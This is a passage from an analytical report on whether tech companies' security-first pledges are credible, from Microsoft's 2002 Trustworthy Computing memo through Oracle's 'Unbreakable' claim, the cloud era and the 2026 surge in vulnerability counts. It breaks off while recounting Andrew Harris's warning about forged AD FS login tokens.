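# How Credible Are Tech Companies' Security-First Pledges? The Record from 2002 to 2026

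## What security-first pledges promise and how to test them

A security-first pledge is a public statement by a company's leaders that security will take priority over features, speed or revenue. The best-known example is a memo with the subject line "Trustworthy computing", which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002. Microsoft's leaders made a second pledge two decades later, and other large software vendors have made their own, often after an embarrassing breach. Customers need to know how far to believe such pledges, because most have little other evidence to judge by.

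Vendors seldom let a buyer inspect their code, and the buyer of an online service never holds a copy of the program. Opet (2025), in *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, complained on behalf of the bank JPMorgan Chase that software rented over the internet is now often the only kind on offer, and asked suppliers to put security ahead of rushed features. According to *JPMorgan CISO Urges SaaS Security Reset*, Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the letter, competition leads many vendors to favour new features over safer products. JPMorgan is one of the world's largest banks and still had to make its case by open letter, so a hospital or a town council has even less leverage.

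Governments do inspect some products, with mixed success. The US government vets cloud services through its FedRAMP programme. ProPublica found that Microsoft had for years failed to give FedRAMP's reviewers the encryption evidence they wanted for GCC High, a version of its cloud for government customers. In late 2024 the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing" the product's security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway because agencies across the government already depended on it, according to Slashdot's *Federal Cyber Experts Called Microsoft's Cloud 'a Pile of Shit'*. The approval came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice, as quoted in Schneier's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (2026), and agencies had to take Microsoft's word on the points the reviewers could not check.

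### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. A patch is a change the vendor issues to repair it, and one patch can repair many flaws. When Microsoft listed 974 vulnerabilities in a single release in 2026, TechInformed pointed out that customers did not face 974 separate updates. Most publicly known flaws receive a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and published "CVE" totals count these records. An exploited vulnerability is one that attackers are known to have used against real targets, and CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps a public list of them.

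Online services add two more terms, token and signing key. A token is a digital pass that a service issues to show that a user has already logged in. A thief who copies it may not need the password. In June 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its code editor that let attackers steal, with a single click, tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store their work (Krebs, 2026, *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026*). A signing key is the secret that a service uses to mark its tokens as authentic. A stolen key is far more serious than a stolen token because the thief may be able to forge tokens for every account the key covers.

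Software is secure by default if it ships with the safer settings already on, at no extra charge. Microsoft's products around 2001 were not secure by default. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), a guide to judging Microsoft's progress published the week after the Gates memo, gives the example of Code Red, a self-spreading program that broke into Microsoft's web server software even on Windows machines that nobody was using as web servers. Their owners often did not know the feature was there to turn off.

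### Four kinds of promise

A pledge usually bundles several promises together, and a company can keep one while breaking another.

A *priority* promise commits a company in advance to putting one goal ahead of another when the two conflict. The classic example is in Gates's memo, which The Register printed in full under a sceptical introduction. Gates told staff that whenever new features compete with security repairs, "we need to choose security". A company can make such a promise without changing anything that day, and the promise has no deadline.

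In a *practice* promise, a company says what it will do and when. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times, lists one from the same week: 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development for February 2002 and take security training. Anyone with access to the company can check whether they did, but that wouldn't show whether they wrote safer code afterward.

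*Outcome* promises concern results, ideally fewer successful attacks. Customers care about these results, which depend partly on attackers no vendor controls. Gates told staff that new design approaches must "dramatically reduce the number of such issues", according to Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002). The "issues" are software flaws, so the promise covers a cause of attacks rather than the attacks themselves. It also includes no figure or date.

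The last kind is *disclosure*, which means telling customers the truth after an incident. Microsoft came close to pledging this in July 2026, when the Windows team wrote in *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) of a responsibility to bring "clarity, transparency and sustained investment" so that customers understand what is happening. That statement concerns flaws that the company finds and repairs. Being candid is harder after a break-in, when the facts may embarrass the vendor and the vendor may hold the only logs.

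### Four tests

The 2002 guide proposed that outsiders judge Microsoft by changes they could measure independently. "In security, what matters are results," it reads. The history that follows applies four tests based on that idea.

Later incidents are the most obvious test of a pledge. A break-in can show that a particular control failed, and sometimes that the company had promised to fix that control. A year with no known break-ins is much weaker evidence, because an intrusion may have gone undetected.

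*Findings of outside reviews* go deeper because investigators such as the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts, can question staff and learn why a control failed. But investigators depend on what the company gives them, as the FedRAMP reviewers found, and a favourable verdict may reflect the customer's dependence on the product. Reviews that follow a disaster examine a company at its worst, so they are a poor guide to its usual performance.

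*Product decisions where security required extra money or time* are the most direct test of a promise to put security first. The 2002 guide called on Microsoft to make several expensive ones: remove scripting from its e-mail programs, ship every product with the fewest possible features installed, and make only security changes to its protocols for a year. A company that makes such decisions gives better evidence of its priorities than any memo does. However, outsiders can see what shipped but rarely the options that managers rejected. A company can also make a sincere sacrifice that does little for security.

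The remaining test is *the accuracy of the company's own reports*, and it works only where a company has said something specific. In May 2026, Anthropic, an AI developer, opened a public ledger of software flaws that its model Claude had found, and put the total at 23,019 findings. When the security firm VulnCheck checked that summer, the ledger still held the 1,611 entries it had opened with, and more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy, The Next Web reported. VulnCheck could establish this because Anthropic had published both a ledger and a deadline. Passing this test is a sign of honesty, but a vendor can report accurately on an insecure product.

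Outsiders cannot check some of the statements companies make about causes. In April 2026, CRN's *Microsoft Discloses 'Monstrous' Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge* reported Microsoft's statement that the month's large patch release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries. A month later, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) credited the company's AI work with finding many of the flaws in the May release. Both statements may be true, but customers had no way to tell.

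### Why incident counts mislead

Comparing incident counts from before and after a pledge is an unreliable way to check it. Attackers spend more effort on Windows than on a small rival's product because a flaw in Windows gives them a way into far more machines, so a comparison of the two vendors' totals mostly measures how widely their products are used. Changes in detection also distort the count. A company that installs better logging will discover break-ins it would once have missed, and its record will look worse in the year it improved. Finally, no data can show how many incidents Microsoft would have had if it had never sent its 2002 memo.

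Counts of vulnerabilities have the same defects, and 2026 was an extreme case. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 47,800 new CVE records in 2025 and about 109,300 in 2026 up to 5 December. The monthly number rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast update that raised the expected total for the year to roughly 66,000, but the actual count passed that in September.

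Most of the rise in reported flaws comes from people searching harder. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted discovery. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), reported flaws on GitHub quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting them more than doubled and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume.

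Record-keeping accounts for another part of the rise. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that two large cataloguers had been adding old flaws. Record-keeping can also lower totals. By June 2026 there were so many browser flaws that Microsoft's update guide stopped listing those in Chromium, the shared code on which its Edge browser runs.

The number of flaws Microsoft fixes is weak evidence of whether it has kept its security pledge. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 monthly release. Its record for an entire year had been 1,261, in 2020. The figure looks bad against Gates's promise to "dramatically reduce" such issues, but the Windows team calls it "evidence that defenders are getting better". The team has a point, since Microsoft fixed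 all but one of October's flaws before any known attack. However, Microsoft had also written in May that AI was finding problems "in code we have already studied closely, mostly within well-understood vulnerability categories", so years of earlier review had missed familiar kinds of mistake. The surge is therefore some evidence about how thorough those reviews were, and almost none about whether Microsoft's programmers write safer code now than in 2002.

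Exploited vulnerabilities make a better measure, because they track harm more closely. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, makes the underlying point that not all bugs are equally exploitable. Of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed in 2026 by mid-October, CISA's list of exploited ones gives a sense of proportion: it had gained 26 Microsoft entries that year. Yet even here the trend depends on who is counting:

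| Source | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, on VulnCheck's data | Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | About 200, against 194 in 2025 |
| KIberblick, on VulnCheck's data | Share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit | Steady at about 1.4% |
| Greig, on Google's data | Flaws disclosed and exploited, January to August 2026 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, doubling the total doubles the number exploited. The Google figures in Greig (2026), *Google*, a news report on the company's threat research, imply a yearly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers who quickly turn newly published flaws into working attacks. In one case, an AI agent discovered a flaw in remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of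 publication and five more groups within a week. However, CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that AI-discovered flaws were no more likely than others to be exploited in the first half of the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organisations can now file records, which changes what the recorded total means.

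The causes of security incidents matter more for judging a pledge than the number of incidents. One break-in through a weakness that the company knew about and had promised to fix is stronger evidence of a broken pledge than a hundred new entries in a vulnerability catalogue.

### A worked example

Gates's sentence about choosing security over features shows how the tests apply. "We need to choose security" is an instruction to staff, so no observation could contradict it, and a company can sincerely issue an instruction that its staff then ignore. To test the sentence, a reader has to turn it into a prediction that when Microsoft's managers know of a serious security problem, and repairing it would delay or weaken a product, they will usually repair it.

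That wording rules out much of the favorable evidence. A repair that requires no sacrifice doesn't force Microsoft to choose between security and another goal, and neither does a new security product that it sells at a profit. The useful cases are those in which the two goals conflicted.

| Where to look | Would support the promise | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Microsoft holds back a product to repair a known flaw | Microsoft ships on time after its engineers have warned of a serious flaw |
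| Default settings | Risky features stay off until a customer asks for them, even if fewer people then use them | Risky features arrive switched on, or the safer setting costs extra |
| Existing features | Microsoft removes a popular feature that attackers could abuse, and accepts the complaints | The feature stays until public damage forces a change |
| Staff and pay | Engineers move from new features to repairs, and bonuses depend on security | Managers reward shipping dates and leave repairs short of people |

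Timing matters in each row. Gates gave one example of the new attitude in the memo, a change to the Outlook e-mail program to stop viruses that spread by e-mail. The Register's writer objected that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get a simple modification. A company that acts after its customers have suffered may only be protecting its reputation, which it would do without any pledge. The February training stoppage is better evidence. If all 7,000 programmers stopped for the full month, Microsoft gave up more than 580 working years of development. But the stoppage lasted only a month and came directly after the announcement, with the press watching, while the prediction concerns what managers do in an ordinary year with a deadline near.

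On a literal reading, a single failure would refute a security-first pledge. That is too strict for a company with thousands of products, where some manager will always get a decision wrong. A fairer standard takes into account who made the decision and what they knew. An oversight in a minor product is weak evidence against the pledge, but a decision by senior managers to leave a known hole in a login system to protect a sale would be strong evidence even on its own. Companies publicise the cases where they chose security, while the opposite cases tend to emerge years later through investigators, court papers or former employees.

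## Microsoft's 2002 promise and its first decade

Bill Gates made his pledge after a year of embarrassing attacks on Microsoft's software by worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network. In the summer of 2001 Code Red infected more than 300,000 machines through Microsoft's web server software, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, and another worm, Nimda, followed in September. E-mail viruses such as Melissa had already shown how easily a program could e-mail itself to everyone in a victim's address book. The research firm Gartner advised businesses to abandon Microsoft's web server, as Schneier (2002) noted in *Crypto-Gram*, a security newsletter.

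Security had little standing inside Microsoft. When Christopher Budd joined the security response team in April 2001, the team was part of the Windows Server marketing department. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo*, Budd recalls that product groups resisted fixes so often that the team kept a list of their usual excuses, such as "It's just a theoretical issue".

Microsoft had also promised better security twice in the previous year, in the spring and the autumn. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, listed both initiatives and observed that the company had always gone back to putting usability first. According to Schneier, Microsoft vice-president Jim Allchin said in November that Windows XP was free of buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker's input spill past its allotted memory and sometimes run as code. Within weeks, eEye Digital Security reported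 a buffer overflow in a feature that XP switched on by default and most owners did not need.

### What Gates promised

Gates presented security as a condition for selling .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet services, arguing that customers would not use it unless they trusted it. His standard was computing "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony". In the full text, available in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he also promised that Microsoft would train all its developers in secure coding, put Windows through an intensive review and give customers repairs automatically. Gates wrote that customers would eventually never have to worry about the security of the software, but he set no date for this.

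Associated Press' *Microsoft Announces Strategy Shift* (2002) reported that engineers' raises and bonuses would depend on the security of their products. The article gave no source for this and said that other Microsoft executives had declined to comment. The memo itself does not mention pay. Six years later, Gartner analyst John Pescatore said in Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft* that the company had changed how it evaluated product managers. Neither article gives a formula or a figure, so outsiders could not tell whether a manager who shipped an insecure product ever earned less.

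### The development halt

Microsoft kept its promise to stop and review Windows. More than 8,500 engineers put new features aside to search millions of lines of code for flaws. Gates told customers in July 2002 that the work had taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million, as Olavsrud (2002) reported in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. Two months of work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 person-years. Microsoft later put the halt at more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks. Both accounts exceed the 7,000 programmers and one month in the original announcement.

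The overrun is good evidence that the pledge was credible, because managers could have declared success after 30 days and gone back to building features. The cost of the halt is less impressive, at roughly a third of one per cent of Microsoft's revenue that year, which was about $28 billion.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

A single review cannot stop programmers from writing new flaws the following year. Microsoft therefore turned the methods of the halt into a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which its senior leaders authorised in 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Two of the Microsoft staff behind it, Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe a sequence that runs alongside ordinary development:

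1. During planning, a central security team gives the product group an adviser, or "security buddy", who helps it settle the security conditions for release.
2. Designers list the attack surface, meaning every part of the product that an outsider can reach, and draw up a threat model.
3. Programmers write to common coding standards. Microsoft banned older functions such as strcpy, which copies text into memory without checking that it fits and so causes many buffer overflows.
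4. Software tools scan the code for known kinds of mistake and bombard the program with malformed input, a technique called fuzzing. Trained developers then read the code themselves, because the tools miss things.
5. While customers try out a test version, the product group holds a "security push", a further round of review that includes old code carried over from earlier versions.
6. Two to six months before completion, the central team conducts a Final Security Review. It re-examines bugs that the product group had dismissed as harmless, and for major products it tries to break in.
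7. After release, engineers trace reported flaws to their causes and update the tools or the training to catch similar ones.

Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable step. For each component of a product, the designers list what needs protecting, how an outsider could reach it, what could go wrong and how likely that is. In a database server, for example, one component might answer requests from any computer on the network, and an attacker could take over the machine by sending it an overlong request. The designers could require the program to check the length of each request, and could leave the component off unless a customer needs it. If programmers later forget the length check, leaving the component off still protects most customers.

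The SDL became mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. The few exemptions included games for very young children. The final review was a weaker safeguard than the word "gate" suggests. Lipner and Howard write that it was meant to give top management a picture of the risk and was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". The reviewers were independent of the product group but worked for Microsoft, and customers did not see their findings.

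### The worms of 2003 and Conficker

eWeek's *From Melissa to Zotob* counts 2002 as a year without worms. Anyone judging the pledge by incidents would have given it full marks that December, although the flaws behind the next two outbreaks were already sitting in customers' machines.

| Worm | Started | Reported scale | Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | About 75,000 machines in ten minutes | Six months earlier |
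| Blaster | August 2003 | At least 100,000 machines | About four weeks earlier |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Millions of machines | About four weeks earlier |

Slammer was the fastest worm anyone had seen. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It exploited a buffer overflow in SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database program. The error was in a networking feature that Microsoft had designed to make the database easier to set up. Hal Berenson, a former manager on the product, had championed that feature. In *Microsoft Trustworthy Computing (TwC)* (2012), he explains that few customers had installed the patch because they had to do it by hand. Many did not know they had the software, because other companies'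 programs included a small version of it.

After Slammer, Microsoft turned off network access to SQL Server by default, giving up some ease of use. It also built Microsoft Update, which extended automatic patching beyond Windows. Both changes fulfilled promises in the memo, a year or more late.

Blaster infected at least 100,000 Windows systems, according to *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005). A similar worm, Sasser, followed in April 2004, when Microsoft was already working on its largest response, Windows XP Service Pack 2. A member of the service pack's team recalls in *Programming Windows* that the project began when Slammer and Blaster "had just hit" and more attacks seemed to be coming.

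The service pack came out in August 2004 as a free update. It turned on XP's built-in firewall, which Microsoft had shipped switched off since 2001. The firewall blocks uninvited connections from the network and would have stopped Blaster. The new settings broke some existing programs, and work on the service pack delayed Longhorn, the next version of Windows, as chief executive Steve Ballmer acknowledged in InternetNews' *Ballmer Beats Security Drum*. Berenson puts the direct delay at about 12 months. Microsoft had postponed its most important product to repair one it had already sold, the kind of choice Gates's memo called for.

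The service pack's effect is harder to judge. Microsoft claimed in 2005 that people using it were 13 to 15 times less likely to be infected by some of the most common malicious programs than people on earlier versions of XP, according to InternetNews' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* (2005). People who install updates tend to be more careful in other ways too, which explains part of that gap but probably not all of it.

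Four years later, Conficker showed the limits of the new process. It exploited a flaw in Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and even Vista, the first desktop version of Windows to go through the whole SDL, so several rounds of review had missed it. The SDL still reduced the harm, because Vista's other defences made the flaw much harder to exploit, and Microsoft gave it a lower severity rating there.

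### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

Oracle, Microsoft's rival in databases, made a far bolder claim around the same time. In November 2001 its chief executive, Larry Ellison, launched a campaign for the Oracle9i database with the slogan "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." Unlike Gates, who promised an effort, Ellison promised a result that a single flaw could disprove.

The British researcher David Litchfield revealed a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server in December. By then he had found at least seven more flaws that were not yet patched, some of which let an attacker run commands on the server, according to The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002). He published details in February, concluding that "Oracle9i is breakable", as quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002).

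Oracle responded by redefining "unbreakable." Mary Ann Davidson, its chief security officer, said the slogan referred to 14 independent security evaluations that the database had passed and to the company's commitment to secure development. Litchfield accepted that explanation at the time and said Oracle's speed in producing patches was good. The slogan also made Oracle a bigger target. According to iTnews' *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*, Davidson later said that probes of the company's network rose from 2,000 to 30,000 a week after the slogan launched.

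Litchfield's opinion of the company did not last. In January 2005 he examined a batch of patches that Oracle had taken eight months to produce and found that some blocked only the sample attacks he had sent in. One sample contained a space, so Oracle's patch rejected any input with a space, and the attack still worked without one. Jericho (2008), in *A Decade of Oracle Security*, a hostile but detailed chronology, compares this with Davidson's testimony to Congress in November 2001 that a vendor constantly issuing security patches did not, at some level, "get it, or care about security". Oracle fixed 90 vulnerabilities in a single release in October 2005.

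### Vulnerability counts before and after

In 2004 Gates published counts of security bulletins, the notices in which Microsoft announces repairs. Michael Howard, the co-author of the SDL paper, repeated them on a Microsoft blog:

| Product | Before | After | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months either side of Service Pack 3 |
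| Exchange 2000 (e-mail server) | 7 | 1 | 21 months either side of Service Pack 3 |

The Windows row covers only bulletins that Microsoft rated critical or important. Windows 2000 predated the rating system, so Microsoft rated its bulletins retroactively. Microsoft also decides how many flaws go into a bulletin, and one 2002 bulletin for SQL Server covered 15. In the two service-pack rows, the "before" figures are also inflated, because Microsoft and outside researchers searched unusually hard for flaws in 2002. The counts would probably have fallen afterward anyway. Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to draw conclusions. A later Microsoft count in eWeek showed a smaller improvement, with 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor.

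The web server that Code Red had attacked is a cleaner test, because attackers had every reason to keep targeting it. Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for the new version in its first two years, for a component that customers had to choose to install.

A comparison by an outsider is better evidence still. Litchfield (2006), in *Which database is more secure?*, counted the flaws that external researchers had found, and the vendors had fixed, in Microsoft's and Oracle's databases from December 2000 to November 2006. The totals were 59 for Microsoft and 233 for Oracle, according to iTnews' *Microsoft beats Oracle in security showdown*. The dates are more revealing than the totals, because in Litchfield's lists 42 of Microsoft's 59 flaws fall in 2002 and only four come later, while Oracle has more than 200 from 2003 onwards. Researchers had announced no flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server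 2005.

Litchfield attributed the difference to the SDL, but the drop began in 2003, before Microsoft had formally adopted the SDL. The 2002 code review must therefore deserve much of the credit. Litchfield knew of good researchers who were still searching SQL Server, so lack of interest does not explain the drop.

Litchfield was not neutral, since his firm had worked for Microsoft on the SDL. A researcher at Symantec asked whether the firm had privately found flaws that Microsoft then fixed without telling anyone. Litchfield said no on a public mailing list the next day, but nobody outside his firm and Microsoft could check his answer. Still, Microsoft would have had to hide very many fixes to close a gap of this size, and Litchfield's lists name most of the Microsoft flaws individually.

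### The seven demands of 2002

On 24 January 2002, nine days after the memo, Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack published *Results, Not Resolutions*, their guide to judging Microsoft. They grouped their recommendations into seven demands. A strict reading of Microsoft's record by about 2012 gives these scores:

| Demand | What Microsoft had done | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data separate from code in e-mail, Office and the browser | Outlook blocked risky attachments. Office gave documents with macros (small embedded programs) their own file type, but did not remove the macros | Partly met |
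| Install only the features a customer needs | Server products shipped with far less switched on. Desktop Windows still installed much that few people used | Met on servers, partly met on PCs |
| Split bundled services into separate parts | Windows Server 2008 let administrators add functions one role at a time. The file-sharing protocol remained a bundle | Partly met |
| Make software resilient, drop automatic updates until they are safe, and abolish central customer databases | Server programs ran with fewer privileges. Microsoft expanded automatic updates and kept its central accounts | Partly met; overtaken on updates; refused on databases |
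| Add auditing and configuration tools, and replace the Registry, Windows' obscure store of settings | Free tools checked for unsafe settings from 2002. The Registry stayed | Partly met |
| Publish all protocols at once, freeze them for a year, and publish new ones a year ahead | There was no freeze. Microsoft put about 30,000 pages of protocol documents online in 2008, after a European competition case | Refused, then partly met under legal pressure |
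| Reward outside researchers and set up an independent body to assess their findings | Microsoft credited researchers, invited them to its own conference from 2005 and launched a prize in 2011. It set up no independent body | Partly met |

The two authors feared that attackers would hijack an automatic update system, which was reasonable in January 2002. A year later, the Slammer worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed a six-month-old patch, and leaving updates to customers began to look like the greater danger.

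Microsoft did the most to meet demands that took engineering time or made its products somewhat less convenient, but resisted those that would have meant giving up control over its protocols, its customer accounts or how its own flaws were judged. The accounts belonged to Passport, a login service, and US regulators brought a case over its security claims that same year. Schneier and Shostack also suggested that Microsoft publish the entire source code of its products, though they said they did not expect it to, and it did not.

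### The pledge and the pressure behind it

A month after the memo, Schneier attributed Microsoft's change to outside pressure rather than goodwill. He credited the researchers who published its flaws, the analysts who then told customers to buy elsewhere, and growing calls to make software companies legally liable for defects. The order of events fits this view. Howard recalled in a twentieth-anniversary article by Microsoft that the .NET group had already stopped development to hunt for bugs in late 2001, after Code Red and Nimda. SQL Server's safer default followed Slammer, and the XP service pack followed Blaster. ;login:'s *Musings* (2020) judges the 2002 halt more harshly, saying it "didn't work" because customers still had to install patches all the time. That is a fair objection to Gates's talk of software that nobody need worry about, but it overlooks the large drop in serious flaws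 in the server products.

People who worked at Microsoft give the memo more credit. Budd writes that it removed the resistance his team had faced from product groups. Berenson recalls that before the memo, his group wanted SQL Server's management tools to warn anyone who logged in to the main administrator account without a password, but the tools were behind schedule and the warning never shipped. After the memo, a proposal to strengthen the same login system made it into SQL Server 2005, and he guesses that managers would have cut it without the memo. Both helped to shape this period and have some reason to think well of it, though Berenson is frank about his own part in Slammer.

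Oracle's record suggests that embarrassment alone was not enough to improve security. The same researcher publicly humiliated both Microsoft and Oracle, but only Microsoft's database largely stopped producing new flaws. However, Oracle had made a different sort of promise, and it faced less pressure because no worm on the scale of Slammer ever struck its customers.

The worms probably explain why Microsoft acted and when. The memo better explains how far the changes spread, because the SDL also covered products that no worm had touched, and security staff could now invoke the chairman's authority when a product group wanted to ship. Adobe and Cisco had no Gates memo, but they too modelled their development routines on the SDL, according to Microsoft (2012). However, Microsoft was under strong outside pressure for most of these years, so they are weak evidence of what its managers would choose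 without it, and the promise later faded.

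## Security decisions in the move to the cloud, 2009–2021

Microsoft never withdrew Bill Gates's promise to choose security over features, but it followed the promise less closely as it moved its business to the cloud, where software runs in the vendor's data centres and customers use it over the internet. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) quotes Gates's memo at length and concludes that Microsoft "has drifted away from this ethos".

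The cloud also changed how attackers worked. Worms such as Blaster had exploited coding errors, one machine at a time. A cloud service keeps many customers' mail and files behind a shared login system, and an intruder who can pass for a legitimate user may not need a coding error. A company could therefore keep removing bugs from its programs, as Microsoft had learned to do, and still leave its customers exposed.

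### Operation Aurora and Google's new login system

In 2009 hackers operating from China broke into Google, Yahoo, Adobe and many other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. They stole intellectual property from Google and got into some Gmail accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group also wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how the companies managed their keys. Investigators link the same group to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. From then on, every large cloud provider had reason to expect attempts to steal its signing keys.

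Google rebuilt its login system after the break-in. An ordinary token is *stateless*: a service checks little more than its signature and expiry date. Google switched as far as possible to *stateful* tokens, giving each one a unique identifier and recording it in a database when it is issued. When someone presents a token, Google looks for that record, which a forged token lacks even if its signature is valid. Outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins cannot use this method.

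Google also began replacing its signing keys automatically wherever it could, so that a stolen key would soon stop working, and it shortened the life of the stateless tokens that remained. To protect the login system, it required a physical security key as well as a password. It also adopted a "zero trust" design, in which being inside the company's network gives a computer no special access.

Customers' programs on Amazon's cloud sign each request, and the signature authorises only that one action. Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys, which limits the damage from any one theft. The Board found that all the other major providers had worked to address key theft in their designs, while Microsoft "had not sufficiently prioritized" rebuilding its older systems.

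That comparison has weaknesses. The Board learned about the rivals' systems from the rivals, and it was seeing Microsoft at its worst. But each practice the Board recommended was in use at one or more major providers, so Microsoft could not argue that they were impractical. Google began rebuilding its most basic systems just after attackers had stolen from it, so the work doesn't prove that it would have acted without an attack. Still, Google carried out a long and disruptive change, which is more than most security pledges have produced.

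### The end of the Trustworthy Computing group

Microsoft had set up a central Trustworthy Computing group to carry out Gates's promise. In 2014 Satya Nadella became chief executive and staked the company's future on Azure, its cloud business, which was far behind Amazon's. In his first memo to all staff, he told them to rethink their past work for a "cloud-first world".

That July, Microsoft announced about 18,000 job cuts, the most in its history. The second round, in September, cut about 2,100 jobs, including an undisclosed number in Trustworthy Computing, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014). Microsoft split the rest of the group between its Cloud and Enterprise division and its legal department. *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) reported concern among security experts that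 the company might be giving security less weight.

Scott Charney, who led the group, rejected that reading in Microsoft's *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014). "I was the architect of these changes," he wrote. He argued that Microsoft had designed its security routines for boxed products released every three years, and that they no longer suited services that changed constantly. His team would stay in charge of the Security Development Lifecycle across the company, but from the cloud division, where it could work more closely with the engineers.

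The word "axe" therefore goes too far, since most of the work continued, and Charney's point about release schedules was sound. But the group lost its independence from the people it had to restrain. Its members now worked for the division that had to catch up with Amazon, so delaying a release meant delaying their own division's main project. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company will fix, was in a similar position a few years later, when the vice-president in charge of Azure's cloud security also oversaw it.

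Former members of the centre told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that the centre later lost the influence it had gained from Gates's memo. They said product managers had little reason to hurry repairs, because their pay depended on releasing new, money-making features. Nate Warfield, who worked at the centre for four years from 2016, called Azure "the Wild West" and said engineers were promoted for launching something new, never for fixing a pile of security bugs. In 2002, by contrast, the Associated Press had reported that raises and bonuses depended on security.

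The centre was also understaffed for the hundreds or even thousands of reports it received each month. Dustin Childs, another former member, said staff learned to look for ways to classify reports as "won't fix". One way was to promise a fix in the next version, which might be years off. Another was to rule that a flaw did not cross a "security boundary", a term that the centre had not formally defined at the time and that outside researchers mocked on T-shirts.

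These are recollections by former employees, none of whom produced a pay formula or a promotion record. But their accounts fit the Board's conclusion, reached separately, that Microsoft's culture gave too little priority to security investment and risk management.

### Andrew Harris and the login weakness

The best-documented decision from this period concerns a warning by Andrew Harris, a login specialist who joined Microsoft in 2014 after working for the US Defense Department for nearly seven years. ProPublica published his account in June 2024.

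In 2016 Harris was investigating how intruders had got into an American technology company's cloud data while leaving almost no trace. After months of research he focused on Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft program that millions of people used to log in at work. An organisation runs AD FS on its own premises. When an employee logs in, AD FS issues a signed token in a standard format called SAML, and cloud services accept that token instead of asking for another login. Microsoft marketed this as "seamless" single sign-on.

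Harris worked out how an attacker could abuse it:

1. The attacker gets into one employee's account, perhaps by sending a fake e-mail.
2. From there, the attacker moves through the organisation's own servers and gains control of the one that runs AD FS.
3. The attacker copies the private key that AD FS uses to sign tokens.
4. Using the copied key, the attacker makes tokens in the name of any user, including those with the most access, and presents them to the cloud service.

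The cloud service accepts the signature as valid and lets the attacker in. The attacker looks like a legitimate user in its logs, and nobody notices that the key was copied because the original is still in place. Organisations that used AD FS with another company's cloud, such as Amazon's, were exposed too.

The weakness was a design flaw rather than a coding error, and Harris accepted that a lasting fix would take time. Google's database check would have been hard to copy, because the customer's server issues the token and another company's cloud accepts it. So in about 2017 he proposed that, as a stopgap, Microsoft advise customers to turn off seamless single sign-on. Their staff would then have to log in a second time to reach the cloud. According to Harris, turning the feature off would have removed the danger.

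### Microsoft's reasons for refusing

Harris took the problem to the Security Response Center, which declined to act, and then to the managers of Microsoft's login products. He recalls that everyone there "violently agreed" that the issue was huge and "violently disagreed" about moving quickly. The response centre gave the first reason below for not acting quickly, and Harris recalls the product team giving the others.

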